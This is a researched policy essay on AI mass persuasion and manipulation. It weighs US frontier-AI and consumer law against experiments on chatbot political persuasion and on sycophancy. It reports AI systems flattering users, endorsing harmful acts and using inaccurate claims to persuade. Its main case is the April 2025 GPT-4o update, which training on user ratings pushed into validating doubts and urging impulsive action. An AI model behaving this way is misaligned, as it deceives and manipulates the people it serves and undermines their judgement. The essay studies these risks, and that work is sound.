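# Mass Persuasion and Manipulation by Frontier AI Models: Between Catastrophe Law and Consumer Law

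## What mass persuasion is and which laws could cover it

Mass persuasion by AI means changing what large numbers of people believe or do through their conversations with one system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A television channel also reaches millions, but it sends everyone the same words in public, where rivals can answer them, while a chatbot talks to each person separately. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, gives three reasons to treat AI persuasion as a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its approach mid-conversation, a long conversation lets it influence someone in steps too small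 to notice, and nobody reviews the vast number of exchanges.

In the United States, mass persuasion might fall under frontier AI laws, which target catastrophes, or consumer protection law, which targets deceptive or unfair trade practices. Neither clearly covers an influence that is slight on each person but large across a population. Whether they apply depends largely on the kind of influence.

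### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dependence

Persuasion is any influence, fair or unfair, meant to change what a person believes or does. A fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise to a reluctant client is persuading him. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. If the coach shames the client about his body, he is manipulating him, even if the exercise would do the client good. El-Sayed and colleagues use this example to show that one conversation often mixes the two, which makes them harder to tell apart in a transcript than in their definitions.

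Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief. The coach deceives the client if he says that the membership discount ends tonight and it doesn't. Shaming someone need not cause a false belief. The DeepMind researchers count only deliberate deception, but the plainer definition above also covers a chatbot that misleads people by mistake, and language models make many mistakes.

Dependence-inducing design covers product features that make users rely on a system, or return to it, more than is good for them. Suppose the gym's app resets a count of consecutive training days after one day of rest, and the client trains on an injured knee to save his streak. The feature has harmed him without any lie or argument. The AI products most often suspected of such design are companions, which are chatbots built for emotional relationships. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products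 optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence.

Researchers define persuasion and manipulation differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also from DeepMind, treat manipulation as one part of persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a separate paper despite the similar title, reserves "persuasion" for open advocacy that the listener can judge on its merits. Some of this is only vocabulary, but it affects how to read a finding that a chatbot persuades people. The finding sounds reassuring if persuasion means only open advocacy, but if persuasion can include manipulation, it leaves open how the chatbot did it. The broader definition is safer for comparing laws because it doesn't settle in advance which influence is legitimate.

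### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm is the wrong in how the influence works on a person, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if it succeeds. The shamed client has suffered process harm even if the shaming fails to get him off the sofa. Honest advice can cause outcome harm without process harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. Philosophers call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning it always counts against an act, although other considerations can outweigh it.

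The same paper argues for looking at the process first. People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given result is bad, and results vary with the person. Advice to track calories, for example, may suit one user but endanger another who is already underweight. The paper also argues that a bad process is likely to lead to bad outcomes, because people who cannot reason well about a choice tend to choose badly.

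Akbulut and colleagues then tested that expectation. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they counted the manipulative cues that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used, as a stand-in for process harm, and measured changes in belief and behaviour, as a stand-in for outcome harm. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether the model influenced participants. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the outcome measure also included changes of mind that honest arguments produced, and ethics ruled out doing participants any serious harm. It still suggests that legislators cannot use one kind of harm as a proxy for the other. A rule against manipulative tactics may miss a system that changes many minds with few such tactics, while a rule that requires damage does not cover failed attempts. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative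 techniques is largely a rule of the second kind, because it includes a condition of "significant harm".

### Where legitimate influence ends

Everyone accepts that lying to a customer is wrong and that showing her good evidence is acceptable, but philosophers have no agreed theory of what lies in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Taken strictly, "bypassing reason" covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising but very little of what people ordinarily complain about. A popular looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. That covers gaslighting and misdirection, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though neither is hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore recommends covertness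 as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires.

People also dispute whether framing is manipulative. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate than when she mentions a 10% fatality rate. She has to mention one of them first, so some conclude that choosing deliberately can't be manipulative. The Encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse deliberately directing it. An assistant that answers a question about a ballot measure is in the surgeon's position, because it has to mention some argument first.

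Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only true claims. He imagines Anna, who is arguing with Bob about abortion. She keeps quiet about accurate facts that Bob would count against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey holds that she wrongs Bob, because he would want to decide based on everything he himself finds relevant. Breakey accepts putting the best arguments first. He also accepts leaving things out for lack of time, although that excuse is weaker in a long conversation. And he sees no manipulation of this kind if Bob has compelling reason to expect one-sidedness, as people do from politicians and salespeople.

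For chatbots, much depends on what users expect. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant a question probably expects it to act more like a reference librarian than a campaign worker. If the operator has labelled the product as a campaign's own assistant, the complaint mostly disappears. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, treating the pursuit of an objective that the user doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to as a central feature of manipulation.

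Anna also *chose* to keep quiet, and it is unclear what would count as choosing in a language model. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a system's output can be manipulative when no human intended the influence. One answer is to define intent more broadly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* adopts a definition on which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This covers systematic patterns but not random slips. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds incentives, covertness and harm as things to examine. The point about incentives is the most practical. If training rewards a system according to how people respond, and the system can easily influence them, it will often have an incentive to do so, whatever its developers intended.

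None of this has produced a test that a regulator could apply to a transcript. Bengio and colleagues describe the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support from legitimate persuasion or from manipulation. Any statute against "manipulation" would be open to the same dispute. Drafters can avoid it by writing rules about false statements or physical injury, which courts know how to recognise, but such rules do not cover influence that involves neither.

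### The two kinds of law

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 is the leading American example. These laws impose duties before any harm occurs, chiefly to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks, but they apply only above high thresholds. A model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a risk counts as catastrophic if it threatens mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in one of several listed ways. If a risk falls outside that definition, the developer has no duty to plan for it as a catastrophe, however likely it is.

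Consumer protection law has a much lower threshold, which doesn't require any deaths, and applies much more widely, covering ordinary businesses whatever their size or computing power. A regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, alleges that a business practice was deceptive or unfair, and a court or agency decides whether it was, usually after customers have complained. Injured people may also be able to sue for compensation under general liability law, though Bengio and colleagues point out that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice when the developer, app builder and user all contributed to it.

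European law takes a wider view of risk. The EU AI Act's "systemic risk" includes risks to society as a whole. But *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU rules apply mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, and that they miss effects that build up across a population from lawful choices about ranking, recommendation and nudging.

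### A ballot and a flattering update

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the gap. In the first, the ballot example, 10 million voters ask the same assistant about a ballot measure, and its answers are true but one-sided. Two percent of these voters, or 200,000 people, switch sides, all in the same direction. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin moves by 400,000 votes. The measure fails by 250,000 votes, when it would have passed by 150,000 without the assistant. The assistant has made no false statement, and no voter has lost any money.

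The second, the flattery example, concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts. A company updates an assistant that has 100 million weekly users, and the new version is slightly more agreeable, so it confirms a seriously false belief for 1 more user in every 10,000, or 10,000 more people in total. One such belief might be that they can safely stop taking a prescribed medicine.

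At the same rates, the two effects grow quite differently with the number of users:

| Users | Voters who switch | Change in margin | Result of the vote | Extra users confirmed in a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | Same | 0.01 on average |
| 10,000 | 200 | 400 | Same | 1 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 40,000 | Same | 100 |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 400,000 | Reversed | 1,000 |
| 100 million | – | – | – | 10,000 |

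The total harm from flattery grows in proportion to the number of users, and each person's injury would be just as bad if she were the only one injured. The ballot effect, by contrast, does not change the result of the vote until the assistant has more than 3.75 million voting users, at which point it reverses the result.

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual harm from collective harm, which is the sum of many individual harms, and both from societal harm, which is a setback to an interest that society holds as a whole. Voter manipulation is one of her examples. In the ballot example, hardly anyone has much of a personal grievance. The 200,000 people who switched lost nothing they could quantify, and many would stand by their new opinion. The voters who never opened the assistant lost the result they would otherwise have had, but they never dealt with the company.

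If there is a wrong here, it lies in how the result came about, and all voters share an interest in that, including those who like the result. Treating the wrong as a sum of very small losses to everyone who wanted the measure to pass would make every lost election an injury to the losers. But there may be no wrong. Newspapers and campaigns have always pressed true, one-sided arguments on voters, and the case against the assistant rests on Breakey's point about expectations, which the company might answer with a clear label. The example also assumes that nobody argues back. Bengio and colleagues note that exposure to competing views could limit the influence of any one source, and they call it highly speculative for now that individual losses of autonomy would add up to societal harm.

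The law recognises summed harm more easily, though such harm is not always easy to prove. Suppose the old version of the assistant already confirmed 5 users in 10,000 in such beliefs. After the update there are 60,000 such users, but the update caused only 10,000 of these cases. The company can see in its data that the rate has risen, but any one of the 60,000 who sues can show only a one-in-six chance that the update was the cause. Smuha calls the general difficulty of noticing and proving such harm the knowledge gap problem. The ballot example also raises what she calls the threshold problem, in which each person's stake is too small to justify the cost of a challenge.

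We therefore need to know whether each rule ever begins to apply as the number of users grows from a hundred to a hundred million, and what triggers it. Some triggers don't depend on the number of users. A developer settles the amount of training compute before anyone uses the model, and a false advertisement is false however many people read it. In the flattery example, deaths and financial losses do depend on the number of users, because if enough people stop taking their medicine, some of both will eventually occur. The ballot example causes neither, even with ten million users.

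## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

The ballot example assumes that an assistant's one-sided answers change 2 votes in every 100. Several research teams have measured how much such conversations change people's opinions. In a typical experiment, participants exchange text messages with a language model instructed to argue for one side. The researchers then compare these participants' opinions with those of people who had a different conversation or none.

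### Policy opinions in Britain

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two rounds of messages, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

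The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with the control group, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5 points, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

Conversation itself seems to help. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies, so the British result needs repeating elsewhere.

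### Vote choice in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* around real elections, because people may hold on to a choice of president more firmly than to an opinion on transport policy. The experiments had more than 5,800 participants across the United States, Canada and Poland, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that in the American experiment a model exchanged three rounds of messages with each participant and argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It had instructions to stay respectful and factual.

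Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The comparison group differs from Hackenburg's, because these figures compare people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the opponent:

| Election | Candidate the model supported | Rise in the candidate's stated vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
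| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The effect of a single conversation is smaller. Harris's share rose by 2.1 points after a conversation in her favour, and Trump's by 1.4 after one in his. The American vote figures are also somewhat weaker evidence because they come from an analysis that the team had not planned in advance.

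The American conversations also raised the stated likelihood of voting among a candidate's existing supporters by 2 to 3 points, without lowering it among the other side's supporters. An assistant could therefore affect an election result without changing which candidate anyone prefers, and a count of people who switched sides would miss that effect.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

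It's possible that any articulate person with nine minutes of a voter's attention would do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 British participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions:

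| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in points | Further lead of the AI models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a first prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

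The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Their partner was either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the model raised it by about 21 pence.

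These experts were working in an unfamiliar medium. Canvassers are skilled largely at talking to people on doorsteps, and here they had to type to strangers with copying and pasting disabled. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that politicians, salespeople or trusted friends might do better. But chatbots also work mainly in text, so the comparison is fair for campaigns that use text messages.

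### What made the models persuasive

The number of factual claims explains much of the difference. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight sets of instructions. The most persuasive set told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political scientists regard well did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. Across the sets of instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

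That is a correlation, and a persuasive model might differ in other ways. The 2026 study tested the link more directly. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell further than their ratings of how well the partner understood them. But the restriction changed length, speed and content together, so the result doesn't prove that each additional fact persuades. A long list of arguments may persuade because it looks like a strong case, or because it is more likely to include one that the listener cares about.

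Post-training, which developers do after the initial, most expensive training run to shape how a model behaves, also affects how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also tried training models to persuade. In their most successful method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download, but only 0.6 for commercial ones. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

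Model size had a smaller effect. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute adds 1.6 points. Among commercial models, whose post-training varies, they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

A legal threshold based on training compute would miss some of the most persuasive systems in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used estimates that put Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the American threshold of 10^26, and the more persuasive GPT-4o below it, at about 3.8 × 10^25. A small Llama model, trained with less than a hundredth of the threshold compute, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added their method for picking replies. A compute threshold would also miss updates that make a model more persuasive without making it bigger.

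### The dispute over personalisation

The evidence conflicts on whether chatbots can persuade people more effectively by tailoring arguments to each user, as many fear. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation, which variously gave the models a participant's initial opinion, his reasons for it, and details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The paper's accepted manuscript gives the effect without personalisation as 8.5 points, so the average gain was about a twentieth of that. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailored messages.

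By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Matz and others that found messages fitted to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Bengio and colleagues describe the literature as mixed, with gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or no gain in others.

Studies of personalization may conflict partly because the term covers different things, such as giving a model a personality profile or a list of demographic facts. The comparison also matters, because even a model with no prior information learns what the user thinks during a conversation and can answer his objections. Personal data may therefore add little in a conversation, whereas a fixed message cannot adapt to the user's replies. There is also an older disagreement about whether people differ enough in what persuades them for tailoring to help. *On the conversational persuasiveness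 of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics of targeted advertising have questioned this, although most scholars accept that targeting works.

The Polish experiment suggests that whether personalisation matters depends on the outcome measured. Lin and colleagues found that the model's effect on vote choice was not significantly smaller when it did not personalise its arguments. But among supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, its effect on stated likelihood of voting was 4.4 points with personalisation and close to zero without. There was no matching pattern for his opponent, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. For now, I doubt that personal data is the main source of a chatbot's influence, at least within one conversation. None of these experiments tested an assistant that could draw on a year of conversations with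 its user.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An automated fact-checker, which the 2025 team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of settings that the researchers identified as most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

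The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to make facts up, it produced more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims was not positively associated with persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. A likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasion is not inevitable, since training on successful conversations raised the accuracy of the open models by almost 5 points and left them as persuasive as before.

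Users are a poor safeguard against inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that a partner had lied or invented things had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Errors may also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

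### How long the effects last

Participants in the first British experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues followed up with their participants some weeks later and found that about a third of the shift remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

After that the effects shrink further. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their expert study, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to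 change a vote in November. Repeated conversations might do more, but none of these experiments tested that.

### From a rating to a vote

An average shift of 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100 can change the votes of more or fewer than 12 people in 100, because a vote changes only when a person's rating crosses the point at which they would vote differently. Suppose 100 voters each vote yes if they rate a measure above 50, and a conversation raises their average rating by 10 points. If everyone moves from 20 to 30, no votes change. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, all 100 change. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the others stay put, ten change.

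Lin's question about voting is therefore the better guide for the ballot example. PsyPost reports an American shift of nearly 4 points on the 100-point scale, while the stated vote shares moved by 2 to 3 percentage points.

Compared with a conversation for Trump, one for Harris raised her share by 3.1 points and lowered his by 2.2, so the margin between them moved by 5.3 points. That is the difference between two opposing conversations. Assuming each accounted for half of it, a single one-sided conversation moved the margin by about 2.6 votes for every 100 people. The same calculation gives 7.9 for Poland and 9.1 for Canada. The ballot example's figure of 4 is higher than the American result and well below the other two.

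The example is much less realistic about exposure, since all 10 million voters ask about the measure. Suppose instead that 10 million voters use the assistant for all sorts of things, and apply three discounts:

- *Assumption 1: one user in ten asks about the measure.* This is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it.
- *Assumption 2: 40% of the effect is left on polling day.* This is roughly what remained after a month in the first British experiments, and it supposes that votes fade at the same rate as policy opinions.
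- *Assumption 3: opposing messages cancel half of what is left.* This is also a guess. It covers advertisements, news, friends and rival chatbots.

| Votes by which the margin moves | American rate (2.6) | Ballot example (4) | Canadian rate (9.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users ask | 260,000 | 400,000 | 910,000 |
| One in ten asks | 26,000 | 40,000 | 91,000 |
| 40% of the effect remains | 10,400 | 16,000 | 36,400 |
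| Opposing messages cancel half | 5,200 | 8,000 | 18,200 |

Without the assistant, the measure would have passed by 150,000 votes. After the discounts, it still passes at all three rates. An effect of 8,000 votes could decide a very close contest, but it is one-fiftieth of the original 400,000.

Timing could undo much of this, because the effect has no time to fade when someone looks up a ballot measure while filling in the ballot. If everyone who asked the assistant did so that late, opposing messages still cancelled half the effect, and the margin moved at the example's rate, the assistant would reverse the result once three-quarters of its users asked. If the effect also faded, the assistant would not reverse the result even if all its users asked. Of the three rates, only the Canadian one is high enough to reverse the result despite both fading and opposition, and only if more than eight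 in ten users asked.

Other differences between the laboratory and the example are harder to quantify. Researchers told the models in these experiments to persuade, whereas the assistant in the example only gives one-sided answers, which probably makes it less persuasive. Users may also notice the slant and resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. But people often fail to notice bias. Bengio and colleagues list a study in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a slanted AI system. Their views moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias.

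### Do paid participants overstate the effect?

Sceptics have two complaints about these experiments. The first is that the measured changes of opinion are partly artificial. The participants were survey volunteers who were paid for their attention, and some may have given the answers they guessed the researchers wanted. Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded, or more willing to play along.

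The researchers have a fairly good reply. In the 2026 study, people who talked to the AI and people who talked to human persuaders had the same incentives to please, yet the AI did better. Hackenburg and colleagues add that inattentive or obliging answers would be unlikely to produce an effect that lasted months. But the lasting effect they found is small, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and they did not preregister the follow-up plan. The donations are better evidence that the conversations had a real effect, although people part with a £1 windfall more easily than with their own money or a vote.

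The other criticism concerns reach, and the replies to it are much weaker. Outside a survey, hardly anybody has to spend 14 minutes, the typical length in the 2026 opinion experiments, discussing a policy with a chatbot meant to change their mind. The researchers largely agree. In 2025 they wrote that perhaps the most important limit on their results was whether people would sustain such conversations voluntarily, and in 2026 they wrote that exposure can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive each message is. But they also point out that campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. People who ask an assistant for advice have also chosen to listen, unlike the audience of a political advertisement.

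On balance, the experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions when people engage with them. They don't measure how often people engage, or how often a deployed assistant pushes them all in one direction, and both matter more to the ballot example than a few extra points of persuasiveness.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

The *International AI Safety Report* reviewed evidence on real-world manipulation up to early 2026. Bengio and colleagues found documented attempts to use AI to change political opinions and to extract money or private information, but limited systematic evidence that such manipulation was widespread or that it worked better than human-made content. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their products, they found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or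 platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated.

Their review gives reasons to expect less influence in the real world than in experiments. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so cheap text does not remove the main expense. People also have more to lose from a wrong belief when a real decision depends on it.

Shares and flags measure public posts, mostly false or misleading ones. The ballot example involves private conversations and true statements, which nobody would flag, and users come to the assistant on their own, so its messages need no further distribution. Low counts of AI-generated propaganda are therefore weak evidence of whether a popular assistant shifts its users' votes. To find out, researchers would need records of what people ask and which political side the answers favor, and the companies hold those records.

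### When true facts do the persuading

Much existing law depends on whether a statement is false or misleading. A rule of this kind would cover some of what these models did, since more than a third of their claims were inaccurate in some of the most persuasive settings. But it would probably not reduce their influence by much, because invented facts did not measurably increase persuasion, and a developer could respond to the rule by making the model more accurate and leaving it just as one-sided.

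Facts in general did contribute to persuasion. The model that argued for Pierre Poilievre in Canada raised his stated vote share by 7.2 points over the conversation, but by only 2.5 points when it avoided facts and evidence. So a rule strong enough to remove most of the effect would have to restrict relevant information, which is also what makes an assistant useful to a voter who wants to understand a measure. Limiting the length and speed of replies also meant that participants learned less, and it reduced the models' persuasiveness only to the level of champion debaters, who are still very persuasive.

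The remaining issues are which true facts the chatbot presents and whether the user knows that somebody chose them. Breakey's objection to Anna applies to a chatbot that withholds accurate points on one side, even if everything it says is true. But while a court can check whether a claim is true, it can only judge one-sidedness by deciding what a balanced answer would have contained, and the two campaigns on a contested ballot measure will disagree about that too. A duty to disclose that an operator has instructed the assistant to take a side would be easier to apply, but it would not cover a slant that emerged from training without anybody asking for it.

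## Flattery and dependence among users of deployed chatbots

The models in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Deployed chatbots can also influence users without such instructions, by agreeing too readily or encouraging people to rely on them. The clearest example came from an ordinary product update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

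The problem came from post-training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If someone shows the chatbot a bad business plan, praise will probably earn a thumbs-up more often than frank criticism. Training on many such ratings therefore makes praise more likely for everyone, including people who wanted criticism.

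The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that these changes, together with the buttons, weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that training had just rewarded. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as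 suicide. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to delay a release.

According to OpenAI's first post about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, all with the same default personality. A human adviser who starts flattering her clients affects only those clients, but an update to a chatbot changes the advice that all its users get within a day or two. At the flattery example's rate of 1 in 10,000, an update to a product this size would confirm 50,000 more people in a seriously false belief.

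Nobody at OpenAI was trying to persuade these users of anything. The flattery pushed each of them further towards what they already thought rather than towards a common opinion, so an update like this is less likely to swing a vote than the slanted assistant in the ballot example.

OpenAI did not estimate in either post how many people the update harmed. The problem also predated the update, so withdrawing the April version could not have solved it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's executives received a wave of puzzling emails in March, a month before the update. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

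### Flattery in eleven models

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly as agreement with factual claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models endorse what a user has done or wants to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

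This seems to be a gap in percentage points, because one of the comparisons starts from a human rate of zero. That comparison uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose posts on which the community had ruled against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. Individual commenters presumably disagreed about some of these disputes, so the gap between a model and any one human adviser is probably smaller. But the researchers got similar results when they used online workers' judgments as the baseline.

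Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in about one in ten of all the statements. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read a neutral reply as agreement.

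They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to see what flattery does to people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where the Reddit community had judged the person wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. All of them then rated how far they felt in the right, and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7:

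| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

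People also preferred the flattering replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and reported more trust in the model. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine therefore seems to do little to protect them from flattery.

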